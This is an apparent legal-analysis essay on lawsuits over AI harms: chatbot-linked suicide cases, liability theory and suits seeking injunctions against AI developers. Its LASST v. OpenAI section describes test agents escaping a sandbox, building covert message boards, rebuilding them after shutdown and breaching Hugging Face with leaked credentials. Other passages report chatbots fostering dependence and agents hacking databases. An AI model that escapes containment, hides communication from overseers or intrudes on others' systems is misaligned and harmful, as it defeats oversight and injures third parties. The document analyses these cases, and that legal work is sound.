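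Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google that October. Her claims included strict liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and deceptive trade practices. She based the last claim on characters' insistence that they were real people. Shazeer and De Freitas had built an earlier chatbot model at Google, which declined to release it on safety and fairness grounds. They left and started Character.AI, and in 2024 Google rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

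Google argued that it neither made nor distributed the app, but Conway let the claims against it proceed on two theories. Garcia had alleged that Google supplied technology for the underlying model and helped build it into the app, which could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component. She had also alleged that Google knew from its own research that the product was dangerous and still provided computing services that the app's developer could not do without, which could amount to aiding and abetting. This part of the ruling should interest anyone planning to sue over frontier AI, because small AI companies often depend for computing power and money on a large company that can afford damages.

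In May 2025 Conway allowed every claim to proceed except intentional infliction of emotional distress. That claim failed because Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact, and because any outrageous conduct was directed at the son while his mother was absent. Conway was also not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

Advocates have sometimes overstated the ruling. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised Garcia's lawyers, wrote that the judge had "pierced the corporate veil" by keeping the founders in the case. But Conway gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on whether the court had power over them, and let them renew their objection afterwards. She also had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so her ruling shows only that a claim is legally possible. A trial judge's ruling also does not bind other courts. Goldman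 warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope.

The case settled before it reached a jury. All the remaining defendants were part of the settlement, announced in a court filing of 7 January 2026, and they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or ask to reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)).

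Character.AI changed its service for minors before it settled. After Garcia sued, it introduced a separate model for users under 18 and tools that let parents see how long their children spent on the app. In October 2025 it announced it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, with a two-hour daily limit in the meantime and new age checks. This was a large concession from a company whose main product was open-ended chat. The lawsuits were probably one cause, but the company was also facing a Texas investigation, a federal inquiry and proposed legislation.

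### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. According to their law firm, Edelson (2026), they allege that the GPT-4o model made him psychologically dependent, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific instructions. They claim design defect, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025.

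On 6 November 2025 two legal groups filed seven more suits in California. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) identified the plaintiffs as the families of four people aged 17 to 48 who had died by suicide, and three adults who had survived, including Allan Brooks of Ontario. The plaintiffs all blame features of GPT-4o such as persistent memory, imitation of human empathy and a habit of agreeing with the user. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week to release the model before Google's Gemini. If a judge allows discovery on that allegation, the plaintiffs' lawyers could see how OpenAI decided that a model was safe to release, which people worried about AI catastrophe also want to know.

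Several plaintiffs are suing both for their own loss and as successors to the person who died. Suing as a successor matters because California generally allows punitive damages on the dead person's own claim but not on the family's wrongful-death claim. The plaintiffs in the suit over the death of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey want an injunction as well as money, according to Tech Justice Law.

On 3 February 2026 a judge coordinated Raine, the seven suits and four others as San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination puts the preliminary stages before one judge but does not decide who is right. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that the judge also paused the cases until a trial judge took over.

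Two later suits concern the death of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Her estate is suing OpenAI in the coordinated state proceeding, and his is suing in federal court. OpenAI objected to facing both suits, but Judge Richard Seeborg ruled in April that both could continue, because whether ChatGPT encouraged violence against others is a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In one week of October, private plaintiffs filed five complaints and eight states sued, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). One of the private complaints came from the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. The families' cases were still pending on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI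 Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

### The social media verdicts

Litigation over social media is the closest parallel that has reached a jury. Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, alleging that the companies designed their services to addict children. The plaintiffs based their claims on features such as endless scrolling and automatic play because Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

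The first of these cases to reach trial in Los Angeles concerned a young woman who had started using YouTube and Instagram as a child. Snap settled the week before the trial, and TikTok settled just as it was due to start (Associated Press, *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial*, 2026). In late March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google liable over the design of Instagram and YouTube, a result that Tech Justice Law welcomed. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million. Both companies said they would appeal.

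The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties in a suit by the state's attorney general. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too. In August, Meta reached a settlement over teenagers' use of social media. Bernard and Hendrix call the settlement a landmark and suggest it may have encouraged attorneys general to take on OpenAI.

Meta's annual revenue is about $200 billion, so $4.2 million is trivial to it. But the Los Angeles trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what the other cases are worth, and a company facing several thousand similar claims has to consider what they could add up to. Section 230 is a weaker defence against the families suing over chatbots than against the social media plaintiffs, because ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model and not from other users. But the families are at a disadvantage because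 a chatbot's manner is much harder to separate from its words than endless scrolling is from the posts a teenager sees.

### Why damages deter less as the harm grows

Compensation helps victims and gives companies a reason to be careful. If a developer must pay for all the harm it causes, it saves money by taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, so regulators don't need to identify those precautions.

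This reasoning fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose an AI project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $20 trillion in harm. The expected harm (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $2 billion. A firm with $1 trillion in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is only $100 million. A $500 million precaution that halved the risk would be worth $1 billion to society but would save the firm only $50 million. A firm that considered only its liability would not take the precaution.

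Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which Steven Shavell analysed in the 1980s. The example favours liability law, because it assumes that plaintiffs would always win and could collect everything the firm owned. After a large enough disaster, there might be no working court, or nobody left to sue. Executives also have reasons for caution that don't depend on tort law, including their own survival and reputations, but advocates would not be suing if they thought those reasons sufficient.

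A legislature could require developers to carry insurance, and an insurer that might have to pay $50 billion would want to inspect the safety work first. But insurance helps only up to the limit of the policy, and no insurer could cover $20 trillion in harm.

### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the American law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts charge AI developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because they cannot collect damages afterward. When a related but smaller accident came to court, the developer would pay the victim's actual loss, plus punitive damages that reflect the uninsurable harm it had risked. Weil would also apply strict liability to the training and deployment of advanced AI, as courts do for blasting with explosives, and require developers to carry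 insurance.

In the example, expected harm is $2 billion and expected liability is $100 million, which leaves a gap of $1.9 billion. Suppose the same project also has a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss that does $10 million of damage and leads to a successful suit. Punitive damages in that suit would have to be $190 billion to close the gap. The firm could pay that, and a precaution that halved both risks would now save it about $1 billion, so it would spend the $500 million that the precaution costs. If near misses were ten times rarer, the award would have to be $1.9 trillion, and the firm would again be unable to pay.

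American courts would not make such an award under current law. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, though malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. Weil would drop that requirement for these cases, which a legislature could do. The constitutional limit is harder to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. For $10 million in damage, that limit is about $90 million, less than a two-thousandth of the $190 billion required in the example.

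Weil's supporters can point out that the Court has sometimes compared punitive damages with potential harm as well as actual harm. With one catastrophe for every hundred near misses, as in the figures above, each near miss represents $200 billion in expected harm, so an award of $190 billion would be proportionate. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and nearly all of the $200 billion would fall on people outside the case.

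A jury would also have to estimate the chance that an accident could have become a catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Weil's defenders can answer that ordinary damages treat that chance as zero, which is also a guess. Another objection is that large awards would give companies a strong reason to hide near misses, so the scheme would also need mandatory reporting. Finally, some catastrophes may come without a smaller accident first. If an AI system behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape control, there would be no earlier victim who could sue.

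The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of event Weil had in mind, because it caused a limited, compensable loss but might have caused much more harm. LASST's suit over it cannot test his idea, however, because a private plaintiff cannot recover damages under the UCL. Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff, but since its own loss can be repaired, it may prefer to settle quietly rather than spend years litigating over harm that others might have suffered.

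## Asking a court to stop development before a catastrophe

Damages deter least when the possible harm is greatest, so some advocates have asked judges to stop AI companies before the harm occurs. This requires them to prove a claim about the future. They brought two such suits in California in autumn 2026. LASST wants OpenAI to stop a type of conduct that has already happened, while the four November plaintiffs want five companies to stop building more capable models.

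### LASST v. OpenAI

LASST sued OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, which controls it, in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. The group's central argument was that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

LASST drew much of its account from reports that OpenAI and METR published in August, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST alleges that OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an internal model without the classifiers that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous cyber work. OpenAI had meant to seal the agents off from the internet. LASST says the agents turned Artifactory, an internal software tool, into a covert message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet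 by 26 May, and took administrator control of it on 26 June. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents quickly built another message board.

According to the complaint, agents used leaked credentials on 10 and 11 July to request access to private datasets on Hugging Face. They then uploaded a malicious dataset that caused the company's servers to disclose confidential information, including more credentials. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrative access to several computer clusters. LASST also cites METR's finding that some agents described the conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical".

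LASST wants its legal fees and an order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through AI agents. The Pulse of NH reports that LASST also wants changes to development practices it considers unsafe.

As far as LASST knows, no AI agent has hacked LASST itself. Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue and then agreed to a takeover by the chipmaker Nvidia. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, then decided it was important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

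OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and is contesting it. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, the company cites in its defence its published technical report, its slower pace of development and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

### The November suit against five companies

Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads the legal team for Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Whitmer and the law firm Gerstein Harrow, who brought the September case, also represent them. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities.

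Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful in their complaint. Two are recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build more capable AI, and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control.

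They seek two orders. One would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best system when they filed. The other would bar the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. The companies could keep selling existing products.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs cite press reports of intrusions to show that the danger is real. They allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. All four allegations concern OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. A judge will want evidence against each defendant, so the plaintiffs will need more specific evidence about Meta and SpaceX.

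Meta declined to comment on the suit. When Bot Mutiny checked the day after the filing, no defendant had answered in court and no judge had ruled.

### Standing through lost staff time

Until 2004, almost anyone could sue under the UCL on the public's behalf. Voters ended that with Proposition 64, after some lawyers used the statute to press small businesses for settlements over technical breaches. The measure added the requirement of lost money or property, though a very small loss is enough.

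Both suits depend on *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, the ruling that lets an organisation count diverted staff time as a loss. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy that discouraged its doctors from referring patients outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, spent at least 200 hours of staff time investigating the policy and advising its members before suing. The California Supreme Court reasoned that staff time has economic value even if the employer would have paid the same salaries anyway. An organisation must have had a genuine mission before the dispute, and it cannot count time spent preparing the lawsuit. The court ruled only that the association should have the chance to prove such a loss.

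LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects and gave three briefings to regulators, civil society and the public. Its fundraising page, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, describes a mission pursued through courts and public advocacy, which helps show that the mission already existed. OpenAI can cite the same page to argue that a group which exists to warn people about AI lost nothing by doing so. The Aetna decision leaves limited room for that argument, because the doctors' association in that case was also pursuing its usual mission.

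The overlap with litigation may trouble LASST more. Its staff briefed people on legal issues and then filed a complaint about the same issues. If OpenAI obtains the timesheets in discovery, it will ask which hours were for the briefings and which for the lawsuit. An organisation that might sue later should record those hours separately from the start.

Irreplaceable has a different difficulty with standing. According to EconoTimes, Irreplaceable claims it shifted resources from other work to address AI risks. But it was founded to prevent dangerous superintelligence, so it will have to identify that other work. The case can continue if at least one of the four plaintiffs has standing.

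None of this would be likely to succeed in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical associations opposed to abortion challenged federal rules that had made the drug mifepristone easier to get. They said they had spent money on studies and public education at the expense of their other work. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". It distinguished an older case in which a landlord's lies about vacant flats had directly disrupted a housing group's counselling service. LASST's briefings look more like the medical associations' public education than the housing group's counselling.

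The companies might still try to move the cases to federal court. They would have to show that the complaints raise a question of federal law, and the plaintiffs have relied on state law throughout. They could not move the cases merely because the parties come from different states. Federal law does not allow that when a defendant is based in the state where the plaintiff sued, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California.

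### Borrowing the anti-hacking law

In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the state Supreme Court said the UCL borrows violations of other laws and makes them independently actionable. A plaintiff can usually sue under the UCL over a violation of another law even if that law gives the plaintiff no right to sue.

LASST accuses OpenAI of violating section 502 of the Penal Code, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which makes it an offence to knowingly access a computer without permission, or to cause someone or something else to do so. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for code such as a virus. Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can bring a civil claim under section 502, which here means Hugging Face and perhaps its customers. LASST therefore needs the UCL to ask for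 an injunction over the same violation.

The word "knowingly" will probably be the hardest part of the statute to satisfy. OpenAI can say that it never wanted its agents to leave the test environment and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. LASST's best reply is what happened in early July. If OpenAI found that agents had compromised Artifactory, took it offline and restarted the tests two days later, then it knew that these agents broke out of restrictions. Law360 put this allegation in its headline, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. But OpenAI could have known that agents had misused an internal tool without knowing that they would break into another company.

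LASST might also rely on what the AI agents wrote. Courts routinely attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, but no settled rule does the same for a program's written reasoning, and a judge may hesitate to create one in a case about a criminal statute.

The UCL also forbids "unfair" practices, even if they break no other law. Business Today quoted LASST's argument that OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions is unfair. Some California courts test unfairness by weighing the harm against the practice's usefulness, while others require a link to a policy the legislature has already adopted. LASST could cite the anti-hacking law under either test.

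The November plaintiffs can use section 502 against the deployment of systems that hack. They most want orders against recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, but no California statute forbids either. For those orders they have to rely on unfairness and public nuisance, which are weaker legal grounds.

### The autonomy defence

Since 1 January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm" to the plaintiff. LASST cites the section because OpenAI both built the agents and ran the test.

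The section removes only one defence. Defendants can still present other evidence about causation and foreseeability, or blame another person. OpenAI could not say "the agents did it, so we are not responsible", but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack through that particular flaw. The plaintiff would still have to prove its case, including the knowledge that the anti-hacking law requires.

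Another problem is that the section refers to harm to the plaintiff, but the agents broke into Hugging Face, and LASST lost only staff time. OpenAI may argue that the section does not apply to a plaintiff whose computers the AI never touched. LASST can answer that the break-in caused its loss too, but it would then be relying on the same contested staff hours to show both that the section applies and that it has standing.

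### Public nuisance

Public nuisance began as a crime that covered acts such as blocking a highway. Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance is something that injures health or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, so a court weighs the harm against the social value of the conduct.

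According to Hindustan Times, the November plaintiffs argue that frontier development qualifies as a public nuisance because of its past incidents and its potential for future harm. Their best Californian precedent is probably *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which an appeal court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for the inside of houses when they knew it was dangerous. The plaintiffs say the AI companies also know of the danger and continue anyway. But lead paint was already in the houses when ten cities and counties brought that case, whereas most of the harm in the AI complaint lies in the future. Defendants will also argue that a series of hacks causes private injuries to particular computer owners and does not interfere with a public right. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to treat the sale of opioids as a nuisance, partly to stop nuisance law from displacing the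 rest of the law on products.

Courts sometimes stop a nuisance before it causes damage. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical-waste site and remove the waste, although nobody had yet fallen ill. Experts had testified that the ground beneath the site, over an old coal mine, would probably subside and let chemicals escape. One judge wrote separately that plaintiffs should need to show a lower probability of harm when the potential harm is severe. AI plaintiffs need that argument, but the other judges did not adopt it, and the village could use ordinary geology to show how the harm would occur.

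A private person can ordinarily sue over a public nuisance only after suffering an injury different in kind from everyone else's. Fear of extinction doesn't meet that test, because extinction would kill everyone. The November plaintiffs may avoid this requirement by borrowing nuisance law through the UCL, on the theory that they then need to meet only the UCL's standing requirements. Defendants will call this an evasion, and whether it is one is open to argument.

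Public officials do not face that obstacle. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, also for unfair competition and public nuisance. He does not have to show lost staff time, so his case could continue if LASST's failed on standing. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be a fair complaint about Bonta's suit, but it would be awkward to repeat in the November case, where the plaintiffs have also sued OpenAI's main rivals.

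Bonta's theory also conflicts with the November plaintiffs'. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses talk of rogue machines as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs. Missing them would be carelessness, which may be enough for a nuisance claim but not for the anti-hacking law, which requires knowledge. And if better oversight would have prevented the attack, the natural remedy is better oversight, whereas the November plaintiffs need to convince the judge that no available safeguard is good enough.

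### Executives' own warnings as evidence

The plaintiffs build much of that case from the defendants' words. They quote Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, and Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction". They cite a Google DeepMind paper that discusses harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

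Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. California makes an exception for an opponent's own statements, including those by people authorized to speak for a company. Amodei's estimate fits that exception well. Altman made his remark months before OpenAI was founded, so he could not have been speaking for it, and many people think he was joking.

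If the judge admits the executives' warnings, they are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger, which matters for nuisance and for any claim of recklessness. They are poor evidence of how large the danger is, because an executive's percentage is an opinion with no agreed method behind it. Defendants can also argue that the executives described the risks to explain their safety work, and that punishing candour would encourage companies to keep quiet. The second argument has some force as policy, but it is not a reason to exclude the evidence, since courts regularly use manufacturers' internal warnings against them.

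Anthropic's share-offering documents may help the plaintiffs more than the interviews do. The plaintiffs quote a passage, filed two days before they sued, in which Anthropic told investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. Companies draft such passages cautiously and include remote possibilities. But a judge deciding on an injunction has to ask whether money could make up for the harm later, and a defendant has told investors that it might not.

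### California's test for a preliminary injunction

A final judgment could take years, so a freeze would matter most if a judge granted it at the start of the case. California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning together with the harm to each side. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker one on the other, but a judge cannot grant an injunction to a plaintiff with no real possibility of winning, however severe the predicted harm.

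Federal judges apply a stricter test, and Musk's ambitious request in his case against OpenAI failed under it. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company while the case was pending. NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* reports that she considered one key issue a "toss-up", which was not enough to justify an order. She also found that some of Musk's evidence was hearsay or media reports, and that the defendants' sworn statements contradicted some of it. The November plaintiffs cite news articles for most of their incidents, so before asking for a preliminary order they would do well to find witnesses who can swear to what happened.

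In 1986 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, reduced the decision to a formula. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* he wrote that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the harm the plaintiff will suffer if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the harm the defendant will suffer if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the order, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it. The formula does not bind Californian courts, and a dissenting colleague objected to it in Posner's own case, but it shows what a request for a freeze implies.

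Suppose the plaintiffs have a 5 per cent chance of winning, and a freeze until trial would cost the defendants $50 billion. The right side is 0.95 × $50 billion, or $47.5 billion. The freeze must therefore avert more than $47.5 billion ÷ 0.05, or $950 billion, of expected harm. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, the freeze must reduce its probability by about 0.95 percentage points.

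| Chance of winning at trial | Expected harm the freeze must avert | Required cut in the chance of a $100 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.95 trillion | 4.95 percentage points |
| 5% | $950 billion | 0.95 points |
| 20% | $200 billion | 0.2 points |
| 50% | $50 billion | 0.05 points |

A stronger legal claim that raised the chance of winning from 5 to 20 per cent would lower the required benefit by almost four-fifths. Research on nuisance law may therefore help the plaintiffs more than another expert on extinction.

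Amodei's 25 per cent is his estimate of the chance that AI goes badly at any time. It doesn't fit this calculation because Hp covers only the harm that an order would prevent between now and the trial. If companies resumed work after two years and nobody had used the time to make models safer, the freeze would have postponed the danger but averted very little of it. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence about what the delay would achieve, such as better methods of control or a new statute.

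The formula also gives odd results when the possible harm is extreme. American regulators value a statistical life at around $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would be valued at $80 quadrillion. A freeze would then pass the test in the example if it lowered the probability of those deaths by about one in 84,000. Almost nobody can rule out a risk that small. Anyone could therefore stop almost anything by alleging that it might end the world, so a judge has to require credible evidence of the danger before applying the formula.

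Posner's formula also covers only harm to the plaintiff, and the nonprofits have lost nothing but staff time. But they can cite *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), in which California's Supreme Court confirmed that private plaintiffs may seek UCL injunctions whose main purpose is to protect the public. By the same reasoning, the defendants can count the harm a freeze would do to the public, including delays to medical research and to better defences against hackers.

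A more practical obstacle is that a California judge who grants a preliminary injunction must normally require the plaintiff to post security, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to have been wrong. The judge sets the amount and can sometimes excuse a plaintiff who is too poor to pay. No nonprofit could post security for even a small fraction of $50 billion. LASST's request might need only a modest sum, because it would cost OpenAI little unless its agents broke into something.

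### The engineered bacteria and the collider

Two earlier cases show how judges have treated requests to stop scientific work because of a disaster that had never happened. In 1983 the activist Jeremy Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends and other groups sued to stop University of California scientists from spraying a field with genetically engineered bacteria. The bacteria lacked a protein that helps ice form, and the scientists hoped they would protect crops from frost. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had approved the test, which would have been among the first deliberate releases of an engineered organism. The plaintiffs feared that the bacteria would spread and affect plants or the climate.

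A federal judge halted the experiment in 1984. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the appeal court upheld the halt but struck out his broader ban on approving any other releases. The judges relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal law that requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions. They found that NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria would disperse, and it had to do the study before the experiment could go ahead. They did not decide that the bacteria were dangerous. Scientists carried out field tests in 1987, after further review, and the disaster did not occur.

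Advocates can conclude from this that a court will stop a new technology over a risk nobody has measured, provided a statute required someone to measure it. AI plaintiffs have no such statute. No federal agency approves the training of a frontier model, and the environmental law does not apply to a company acting without federal involvement. SB 53, California's 2025 safety law, does not require developers to wait for approval. The fate of the broader ban is also a bad sign for the November plaintiffs, because they are asking for something closer to that ban than to the order that survived. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has made such orders harder to get. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), it lifted a nationwide ban on planting genetically engineered alfalfa even though the government had broken the environmental law.

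In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared it would create microscopic black holes or a form of matter called strangelets that could consume the Earth. They sued the US Department of Energy, which had helped pay for the machine, and CERN, the European organisation that built it.

The district judge dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* that September because the American share of the cost, about $531 million and less than a tenth of the total, did not make the collider a major federal action. In 2010 the appeal court also ruled that the case could not proceed, but because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The judges held that the plaintiffs' fear was speculative and that the American government did not control CERN, so the government's failure to write an environmental report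 could not have caused "the alleged injury, destruction of the earth".

The November plaintiffs are better placed than Sancho was. They are suing the companies that run the projects, and a Californian court has jurisdiction over those companies. Physicists had a strong reply to Sancho, since cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. No comparable record exists for artificial superintelligence. AI company leaders have also told reporters that their technology might kill everyone, which CERN's directors did not say about the collider. AI agents have already broken into real computers, although that harm is far smaller than extinction. The ruling on speculative fear would still be a serious threat to the plaintiffs' case in federal court, which gives them another reason to avoid it.

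### Objections and replies

Defendants will say that the claims are speculative. That objection is weak against LASST, because the break-in happened. OpenAI's better argument is that it has changed its practices and that courts should not forbid conduct that is unlikely to recur. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which would make recurrence easier to prove. OpenAI's voluntary pause on training its most capable models makes an order seem less necessary, but it also makes one less burdensome, since a company that has already stopped loses less from being ordered to stop.

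The objection is much stronger against the November suit. Its plaintiffs have to connect hacked databases to human extinction through several steps that experts dispute. They could instead ask the judge to protect the public from more intrusions like the ones that have already occurred, and cite the risk of extinction as a reason to act quickly. That case would be easier to prove, but it would only support an order to contain agents, not an order to stop building better models.

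A related objection is that judges are not competent to decide how fast a technology should develop. OpenAI made a version of this argument after Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar who lives in Hawaii, asked a federal court in 2025 to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company adopted safety measures it had endorsed. Hunt wrote in the Scientific American article *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that the company called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president. That doctrine is a federal one, but California has its own version, under which a judge may decline to issue a UCL injunction that would require setting complex economic policy or supervising an industry.

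LASST can reply that the legislature has already made the policy by outlawing unauthorised access, and that judges routinely enforce statutes. The November plaintiffs cannot make that argument about recursive self-improvement. They can argue that no agency has the power to license frontier models, so there is no regulator for a judge to defer to. Defendants will argue that legislators could have created such an agency and decided not to. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which is about the collider, the law professor Eric Johnson suggested that judges could proceed without mastering the science by asking whether the people vouching for safety have money or careers at stake, and whether their past assurances held up. The answers would reflect poorly on the AI companies, but a judge could not use them to determine how likely a catastrophe is.

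Both proposed orders also have drafting problems. Because disobeying an injunction is contempt, a company must be able to tell in advance what the order forbids. One order uses the term "more capable," which has no agreed measure. A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at writing code, or equally good and ten times cheaper to run. Read literally, the order would also block a safer model if it was more capable. Yet it might let OpenAI release GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it held back in September over security concerns, if that was its best system on the day of the filing. Companies could get around the ban on AI systems that direct research "autonomously" by having an employee approve each step without reading it. LASST's order, by contrast, would mostly require OpenAI to obey a law that already binds it, and judges dislike such orders.

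Better drafting could fix some of this. A judge could cap the computing power used in training, or name the tests that define capability and appoint an expert to run them, though companies would then look for capability gains that the cap or tests missed. Florida's pending motion would instead let OpenAI continue with safeguards that an outside party had approved. As a fallback, the November plaintiffs could ask for an order requiring companies to test hacking agents only on machines with no route to the internet and to report every escape to the court within a day. A company would know whether it had complied, and a judge would not need to decide how intelligent the model was.

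Finally, an injunction binds only the defendants. Developers in China could continue, and so could American companies that the plaintiffs did not sue. The Trump administration has cited competition with China as its reason for avoiding broad regulation. If less careful developers took the lead during a freeze, the order could increase the danger it was meant to reduce, and Hp in Posner's formula would shrink or even become negative. The plaintiffs can answer that the five defendants do much of the work that others copy, so a halt would slow their followers too. How much it would slow them is uncertain.

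The reply works better among the defendants themselves. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* noted that Altman, Amodei and Musk all voiced support in the autumn for an industrywide slowdown. Each has reason to fear slowing alone, and companies that agree privately to slow together risk an antitrust suit like the one already filed against four of them. They would have a much better defense if they were all obeying the same court order. An executive who wanted a slowdown could therefore tell the company's lawyers to accept a narrow order on condition that it covered all five developers. However, the judge could not impose it on the other four without their consent or a ruling against them.

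## Getting public enforcers to sue

Consumer-protection statutes authorise state attorneys general to sue on the public's behalf, so they do not share LASST's difficulty with standing. Advocates therefore have good reason to take their evidence to public officials, even though the officials then decide what to do with it.

### What an attorney general can do

Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act is a typical consumer statute. The attorney general may sue after investigating and deciding that a case serves the public interest. A court can then impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. This standard is much easier to meet than the malice California requires for punitive damages.

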